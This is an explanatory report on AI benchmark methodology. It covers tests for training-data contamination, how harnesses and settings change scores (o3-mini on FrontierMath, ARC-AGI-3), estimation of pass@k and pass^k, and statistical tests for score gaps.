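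Results on OLMo 2 were somewhat better. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.66, and the best method reached only 0.68. Mathematics benchmarks were much easier to detect than other text. The more effective methods averaged 0.88 on questions from GSM8K, compared with 0.57 on mathematical web pages. With the largest OLMo models (32 billion parameters), the top five methods were nearly perfect on GSM8K. OLMo 2's developers had deliberately trained the models on GSM8K's training questions, about six times each, so a single copy on a web page would be harder to detect. Still, these tests could be useful for catching a developer who had trained an open-weight model on a mathematics benchmark.

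An auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and a threshold above which a text counts as seen. The threshold should be set using questions of the same type that the model has not seen. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to give false positives on texts made up of common words, because the model assigns them high probabilities whether or not it has seen them. Paraphrasing causes false negatives. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% scored about four points lower out of 100 on paraphrases of short texts than on the originals, where its score was already not far above chance.

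Averaging over hundreds of questions strengthens a weak signal, so an auditor can tell more about a whole benchmark than about one question. But averaging also strengthens any other difference between the two sets of questions. When the OLMo 2 researchers stopped matching seen and unseen texts, one method's AUC changed by as much as 0.42, and most methods' AUCs rose on some kinds of text and fell on others.

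### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues use the order in which a benchmark lists its questions, so their test doesn't need comparable unseen questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, but a model that trained on the file may.

The simple version of the test computes the log probability of the whole benchmark in its published order, shuffles the questions m times, and computes the log probability of each shuffled version. The p-value is

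p = (1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.01, and getting much stronger evidence this way takes an impractical number of shuffles. The second version therefore divides the benchmark into r consecutive blocks, or shards, and shuffles the questions within each one. For shard i it computes

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

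If the model has not seen the benchmark, these differences should average about zero. A one-sided t-test checks whether their average s̄ is above zero, using

t = s̄ / (SD / √r)

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences.

To measure how sensitive the sharded test is, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. The sharded test detected every set that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion. It missed all three sets that appeared only once, and in a further experiment detection became reliable at about four copies. Missing single copies may matter little, because earlier work cited by the team found that one copy barely affected scores.

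The team then tested several public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Because the team ran around 40 tests, one result that low is only borderline evidence. As a control, the team ran the tests on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and found no significant results.

The order test gives false positives if the published order is not arbitrary, for example if the questions are numbered or go from easy to hard. Many mathematics contests order their questions by difficulty, so the test suits a shuffled set like GSM8K better than a list of AIME papers. It gives false negatives if the model saw the questions in a different order, as paraphrases, or in separate posts. Like Min-K%, it needs log probabilities. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* describes a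 variant for multiple-choice questions that shuffles the answer options within each question and checks whether one arrangement is unusually probable.

### Contamination during reinforcement learning

All of these probability tests rely on pretraining making the training text more probable. Reinforcement learning instead makes the reasoning that earned a reward more likely, and may leave the probability of the question's wording unchanged. The tests may therefore miss questions that a model saw during reinforcement learning. Developers now use this method heavily to improve models at mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

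In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) put half the questions from several benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, into the reinforcement-learning data of two small models. They then tried to tell which half each model had trained on. Min-K% and similar tests had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53, even when the team applied them to the model's answers instead of the questions.

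Their own method, Self-Critique, is based on the observation that models tend to settle on one line of reasoning for problems they were rewarded for solving. The auditor asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. For each solution, the auditor records how uncertain the model was at each token, then compares the two patterns. If they are very similar, the model has stuck to its original path, which suggests that it trained on the problem. The auditor needs the probabilities of at least the few most likely tokens at each step.

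Self-Critique had average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 on the two models, which is better than chance (0.5) but far too weak to show that a model has seen a particular problem. The AIME results are imprecise because each is based on 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, giving a standard error of about 0.09. On OLMo 2's post-training data, Self-Critique scored 0.47.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that were fine-tuned on benchmark questions and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning one model on the questions raised its scores by an average of almost nine points more than fine-tuning on clean data did. Several tests could detect the contamination at first, but they became much less reliable after reinforcement learning, even though the models kept most of the extra points. Adding the benchmark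 questions only to the reinforcement-learning data made no significant difference to scores, although these training runs were short compared with those of leading reasoning models.

A negative result from a detection test is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every kind of contamination. It advises auditors to record what access they had, how they calibrated the test, how often it gives false positives, and how long the benchmark had been public before the model's training data ended.

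### Comparing scores on old and new questions

Evaluators can also give the model new questions similar to the old ones and see whether its score falls. This needs no access to the model's probabilities or training data, so it works for any model that outsiders can use. It also measures how many points the model gained from having seen the old questions, which is what evaluators care about most.

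*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people in the style of GSM8K. The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems, and almost all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to show larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explained some of the difference.

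The frontier models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have seen GSM8K but been able to solve similar problems without it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even contaminated models could do much of the mathematics. Phi-2's score fell six points on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them.

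A lower score on new questions could also mean that they are harder. Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Other people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets, but this check is probably weak because such old models solve few problems of either kind.

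An evaluator can use a reference group like this to adjust the result:

excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (reference group's old score − reference group's new score)

Suppose a model scores 90% on old questions and 80% on new ones, while people who have seen neither set score 60% and 54%. The new questions appear to be harder, since people score six points lower on them, so contamination could explain only about four points of the model's ten-point drop. This correction is rough because a six-point drop from 60% may not reflect the same increase in difficulty as a six-point drop from 90%. The comparison also requires people who haven't seen the questions, and for research-level mathematics it is hard to find enough people who could attempt them.

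### Altered problems

An evaluator can alter old problems instead of writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with grade-school word problems. According to Angulo and colleagues, models with high scores often failed when Mirzadeh's team changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method of solution still works in the simple version, but a small change to the wording makes it fail in the hard version. In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order and the second must be sitting next to both the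 first and the third, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version right in half of 20 attempts, and some of its mistakes came from treating the problem as the original one and answering 1/12.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94% to 78%, and GPT-4o from 67% to 39%. Memorisation can't explain all of the decline, because the researchers deliberately made the problems harder. They examined 20 of the errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying a remembered method where it did not fit.

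The simple versions give a cleaner comparison. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers are free to use, and 115 from its test set. If the alterations had made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both groups. A fall on the training problems alone is a sign of memorisation.

| Model | Training problems: original → simple version | Test problems: original → simple version |
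|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% → 61.0% | 64.3% → 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B is the clearest case. It solved 53 of the training problems in their original form but only 12 after the changes, and did no worse on altered test problems than on the originals. Most of its success on the training problems must have come from having seen them. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o show a smaller effect in the same direction, and o1-mini shows none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test problems than on the training problems, which could reflect exposure to the test set or chance, since seven points is eight of the 115 problems.

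### Contests after the training cutoff

A contest held after a model's training cutoff provides new questions at no extra cost. MathArena therefore tests models on contests soon after they take place. In 2025, its developers reported strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024, which was online before many of the tested models finished training.

Contests vary in difficulty from year to year, so evaluators need to compare the change in a model's score with the change in human contestants' results. They should also combine several contests before drawing conclusions, because the two AIME papers in a year have only 30 problems between them, and a fall of ten percentage points is just three problems. A new contest problem may resemble an old one closely enough for a model to reuse the solution. Contests also don't stay new. AIME 2025 came after the training cutoffs of the models that Tao and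 colleagues used, but models trained since may well have seen it.

Evaluators in specialised fields use the same approach. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests 20 models on questions about company reports, with the questions kept private until the benchmark's release. It looks for remaining contamination by comparing models with different training cutoffs. Models with later cutoffs are usually better anyway, so their higher scores don't by themselves show contamination. The evidence is more convincing if the newer models improve on the exposed questions but not on equally difficult unexposed ones.

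### The held-out problems in FrontierMath Tier 4

GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2025 give a rough check on whether OpenAI's access to 28 of the 48 problems helped its model. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across the two runs, including five of the 20 withheld from OpenAI. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, the solve rates would probably be similar, but the model solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others.

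The difference could easily be due to chance. If the eight solved problems had been picked at random from the 48, five or more would be held-out problems about 18% of the time.

The comparison had little chance of detecting contamination because so few problems were solved. If only one of the eight solved problems had been held out, the result would still have looked unremarkable, since one or none would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Only a result of none, which had a 0.8% probability by chance, would have been clearly suspicious. Even if OpenAI's access had tripled GPT-5 Pro's odds of solving a problem, the chance that none of the solved problems were held out would have been only about one in eight.

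The actual result is some evidence against a large advantage. If access had doubled the odds of solving a problem, five or more of the eight solved problems would have been held-out ones only about 3% of the time. A smaller advantage is still quite possible. The calculation also assumes that the two groups of problems were equally hard. They may not have been, especially since many of the problems later turned out to be faulty. Results from other companies' models would help to check this. If those models also did better on the 20 held-out problems, those problems were probably easier.

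### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs taken from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed those with obvious faults. On 23 February 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

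OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

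The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the 362 tasks it did not audit.

The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 identified this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model could have learned this from the project's release notes without having seen the benchmark.

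OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, varying the prompts over up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced parts of the original repair or the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the correct solutions, so OpenAI used a second model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much of them.

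This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score, so the results don't show how to correct the published scores or which company's models benefited most. The company recommends using the public part of SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, instead. The same questioning also revealed contamination there, but much more rarely, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

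## Fixing the conditions of the run

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how long the evaluator lets it work, what tools the evaluator gives it and how many attempts the evaluator counts. A comparison between two models is hard to interpret unless these settings are known for both.

### Settings that change a score

Most frontier models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high effort on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath in 2025. The difference is about six problems out of 290, which could be due to chance. Effort can matter much more on longer tasks.

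A token limit lowers the score if the model runs out of tokens before it has an answer. In the run where GPT-5 scored 25%, it exceeded Epoch AI's limit of 100,000 tokens on 3% of the problems. With ten times the limit, it scored 29% and never ran out. The problems that had been cut off can directly explain at most three of the four extra percentage points, and the rest is probably variation between runs. Epoch AI has since adopted the higher limit, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

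The prompt and the tool details can also matter. In its current prompt, Epoch AI tells the model its token limit, recommends starting with a plan and asks it to check its answer before submitting. The Python tool doesn't keep variables between calls. Each call is limited to 30 seconds, so a model searching through a very large number of cases has to split up the search or find a shorter method.

Access to Python makes some contest problems much easier, because a program can try every case. OpenAI reported that its o3 model with Python solved 98.4% of the AIME 2025 problems in one attempt, but warned against comparing such results with those of models without tools.

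Web access helps with problems that depend on obscure results. Epoch AI collected 127 FrontierMath runs by various models and found 14 problems that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had solved. It was the only system in the collection that could search the web. GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other system had, in 32 runs.

Evaluators can also run a model several times and submit the most common answer. With eight attempts, this is called consensus@8, and it raised o3's AIME score to 100%. A developer could build this vote into its harness and describe the result as a single attempt, so "one attempt" may mean different things in different reports.

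### The two scores for o3-mini

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI ran its own test of the model and got 11%.

OpenAI and Epoch AI both ran the model at high reasoning effort. OpenAI disclosed that it had prompted the model to use a Python tool. Epoch AI used its own harness and the full set of problems. It said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods, and that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computation or different questions.

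Different questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If o3-mini solved 11% of the full benchmark and 32% of some part of it under the same conditions, that part could contain at most about a third of the problems (11/32), and it could be that large only if the model failed every problem outside it.

OpenAI's other results for o3-mini suggest that the setup mattered more. OpenAI also published a score of 10% or less for the same model, close to Epoch AI's, and a score of 20% with eight attempts. The model therefore solved more problems in one attempt with OpenAI's strongest setup than in eight attempts with a simpler one. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later read the reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. The extra computation may have helped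 most on hard problems. OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest tier, almost as high as the overall score, while Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get this level of performance from the model. The 11% score was therefore more useful to someone choosing a model at the time, while the 32% score was better evidence of what such a model could do with far more computation. GPT-5 scored close to 32% in Epoch AI's harness later that year.

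### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@16 is to run a model 16 times and count the questions it solved at least once. A steadier estimate comes from running the model more often and averaging over all the possible groups of 16 attempts. If a model attempts a question n times and gets it right c times, the estimate of pass@k for that question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. Averaging the result over all questions gives pass@k for the benchmark.

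For example, if a model gets a question right in three of ten attempts, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A common shortcut is to calculate 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate, which gives 83%. The shortcut's estimate is too low on average, because errors in the estimated failure rate don't cancel out when it is raised to a power. The formula above is unbiased, so its estimates would average out to the true value if the evaluator repeated the experiment many times.

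OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 27% with one attempt to 49% with 16.

| Attempts | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 34% | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% |
| 8 | 45% | 43% |
| 16 | 49% | 45% |

If ChatGPT Agent had a 27% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, 16 independent attempts would have solved over 99% of them. It solved far fewer because it kept failing the same problems. It was slightly behind GPT-5 with one or two attempts but ahead from four onwards. These gaps are small, and web access may account for some of ChatGPT Agent's gains, but they show that the number of attempts can affect a ranking.

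Pass@k is only meaningful when guessing rarely works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guessed at random would have a pass@16 of 99%. Using pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which of the k answers is right. A user who can't check the answers gets something closer to pass@1 or a majority vote.

### How much of FrontierMath was within reach in 2025

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that less than 70% of Tiers 1 to 3 was within reach, based on extrapolating these repeated runs. Each doubling of the number of attempts gained about one percentage point less than the doubling before it. Epoch AI extended this trend until the gains stopped, which added seven points to the 57% already solved, on the generous assumption that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would solve entirely different problems. It then guessed that all the other models might add another six points, as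 much as ChatGPT Agent alone.

The extrapolation could have missed problems that a model solves very rarely. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. Even if all ten unsolved problems that Epoch AI retried had been like this, GPT-5 would still have had about a 28% chance of solving none of them in 132 attempts at each.

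Later models have scored well above 70%. Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which the estimate did not cover. These results show that models released within a year could solve most of the problems, but they don't refute the estimate, which was about the models of 2025.

The faulty answer key is a more serious problem for the estimate because it capped scores at about 57%, which may explain much of the apparent limit. Running the same models repeatedly on the corrected version would show whether it does.

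Epoch AI also suggested using its records to interpret later gains. If a new model scores higher by solving problems that earlier models had solved occasionally, it is more reliable. If it solves problems that no model had solved, it has probably gained a new ability. To apply this to FrontierMath, an evaluator would first have to regrade the old answers with the corrected key.

### Solving a question every time

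For work that nobody will check, pass^k, the share of questions a model solves on all k attempts, is more useful than pass@k. For a question with c correct answers in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that gets a question right in eight of ten attempts has an estimated pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of 33% on that question.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on pass@4 and pass^4. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first also scores 50% on pass@4 and pass^4, but the second scores 94% on pass@4 and 6% on pass^4. GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, which shared four of their six solved problems, were between these extremes.

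In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. The same five averaged 86% when each had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

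The stricter measure also separated the models more clearly. The top five scored within two points of one another on a single try, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 points.

These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are on simple questions in general. A family was included only if its original question caused at least one error when five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried it four times. This favours questions that models answer inconsistently, and may put those five models at a disadvantage. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about consistency in mathematics. An evaluator could test consistency in mathematics by applying the same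 measure to repeated runs of a mathematics benchmark.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The clearest example of a harness changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model has to work out each game's rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark doesn't test mathematics or specialised knowledge, but harnesses are likely to have similar effects on any long task.

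OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness lowered the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, a method called compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

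ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that it uses a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize was running models with both the standard setup and an adapted harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort.

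| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapted one. In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort. The maximum effort setting cost the least in both harnesses.

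The gap between the two setups remained with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The improvement over GPT-6 Astra is visible only on the standard setup, because the older model was already close to the maximum score on the adapted one.

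The choice of setup can also change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. However, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The same list can mislead readers about the pace of progress. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an apparent rise of 92 points in two months. But the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. On the standard harness, the score still rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% score when it declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

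### Equal budgets, equal cost or best effort

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. An evaluator has three main options.

Under **equal budgets**, every model gets the same harness, tools and limits, so a developer can't gain an advantage by putting more work into its setup. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, and its benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, also has a fixed budget. But identical conditions can still favour some models. A harness that discards reasoning will do more damage to a model trained to rely on that reasoning, and the same token limit can allow some models more text than others because models divide text into tokens differently.

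**Equal cost.** Every model gets the same amount of money to spend, so a buyer can see what each one can do at a given price. Mowshowitz notes that in most of the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, its models and Anthropic's had similar best scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score much more cheaply. He adds that OpenAI chose charts that made its models look good. Two models with the same best score may therefore score very differently at equal cost. Equal-cost comparisons go out of date whenever prices change.

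In a **best-effort** comparison, each model gets the setup that suits it best. This is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, such as whether it could solve a research problem. It is also closer to how people use a model in its developer's own products, which was OpenAI's main argument. However, the result partly reflects how hard someone worked on the setup, and a developer usually works hardest on its own model.

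The most informative way to compare frontier models is to report results both with equal budgets and with best effort, as ARC Prize now does. If one model leads on both, the choice of setup is unlikely to explain its lead. If the order changes, as it did for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither result alone supports a general claim that one model is better.

### What an evaluator should disclose

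Readers need at least the following to compare a score with another one:

- the exact model version and reasoning effort, and whether the public can use that version
- the version of the benchmark and which questions the evaluator used
- the prompt and harness, including what the model can remember between steps
- the tools available, with any time limits, and whether the model could search the web
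- the token limit, and how many questions the model failed because it ran out
- the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose or combined the answers
- the total cost
- who ran the model and who graded the answers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath page lists many of the conditions of its runs, including the full prompt, the Python library versions and the code. It also provides logs of runs on the public problems. Logs are useful because an evaluator can be wrong about its own settings. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high effort for its 32 repeated runs, but a bug in its software set the effort to medium.

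## Deciding whether a gap in scores is more than chance

Two models tested under the same conditions will rarely get the same score, even if they are equally good. An evaluator therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. Much current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample and the score as an estimate of what the model would get on all questions of that kind.

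### The standard error

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. If a model solves a share p of n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the gap between two models, A and B, that answered separate sets of questions,

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The same formula works when an evaluator knows only the two models' total scores. On the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and Google's AI co-mathematician reportedly scored 76%. Calculated over the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, the standard errors are 5.1 and 6.7 points. The standard error of the gap is 8.4 points, so the 12-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors.

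If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, which requires a gap of more than about 1.96 standard errors. If the same two scores had come from the 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the gap about 3.8 standard errors. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large about once in 6,000 comparisons.

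A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the gap on 41 problems, it runs from −4 to 28 points, and on 285 problems it would run from 6 to 18. The first interval includes both zero and a very large advantage for Claude Fable 5, so a gap that isn't significant doesn't prove that two models are equal.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use is too strict. For example, on 285 questions, scores of 88% and 81% have overlapping intervals (84% to 92% and 76% to 86%), but the gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant.

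### Two sources of randomness

Chance affects a score through the choice of questions and through the way the model happened to answer them. Let x be the model's probability of solving a particular question. The p(1 − p) in the standard error is the sum of two parts:

p(1 − p) = (variance of x between questions) + (average of x(1 − x))

Both models in the earlier example have a pass@1 of 50%. The first always solves the same half of the questions, so its score varies only with which questions are chosen. The second has an even chance on every question, so all the variance in its score comes from randomness in its answers. A single run gives both models the same standard error, but more runs would reduce it only for the second model.

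If the model attempts every question K times and the evaluator averages the results, the second part shrinks to 1/K of its size and the first stays the same. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The evaluator should average the attempts at each question first and then calculate the standard error from those n averages, because ten attempts at each of 41 problems do not give 410 independent results.

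Whether to count the uncertainty from the choice of questions depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all questions like them. Someone who wants to know which model solves more of these 41 problems can ignore this uncertainty, but it matters to someone who wants to know which is better at research mathematics. The researchers analysed results from 22 frontier models, and NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

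Some evaluators try to remove the second part by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, also warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

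### How much contest scores vary between runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured this variation on competition mathematics in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They ran nine small open-weight models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 questions), AMC 2023 (40 questions from an easier American contest) and MATH-500 (500 questions from MATH).

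Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs with different random seeds, with the most variation on the two small contests. The standard deviation of a score on AIME's 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers are independent, so the upper figure is probably the distance between the best and worst runs. A single run on AIME is weak evidence for a gap of a few points, since one question is worth 3.3 points. Several research teams had reported that reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, but their gains fell within the original model's variation between seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

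Scores averaged over several attempts can still vary with the random seed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports averages of eight attempts per question for each of three seeds. Qwen3-1.7B scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on a 2025 Harvard–MIT contest. Its averages across four contests varied much less, from 34.0% to 35.3%.

Frontier models' scores should vary less between runs because these models solve nearly all AIME questions. For a model that scores 95%, the standard deviation between runs is at most 4 points. But the gaps between frontier models are smaller too, and 4 points is still more than one question is worth.

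Repeated runs on one year's exam also can't show whether that exam happens to suit the models. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and found that scores differed greatly between years, with most models doing substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. Exposure to the older exams during training may explain part of this variation, but an evaluator who used only one year's exam would have missed it.

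### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, they share much of the luck in which questions were chosen. An unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. The paired standard error takes this into account:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. The evaluator can get the same standard error by subtracting one model's result from the other's on every question and calculating the standard error of the mean difference.

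If both models have the same standard error and r is 0.5, the standard error of the gap equals the standard error of either score. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that this works as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks. In the Tier 4 example, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error of the gap from 8.4 to 6.0 points, so the gap would be about 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.4.

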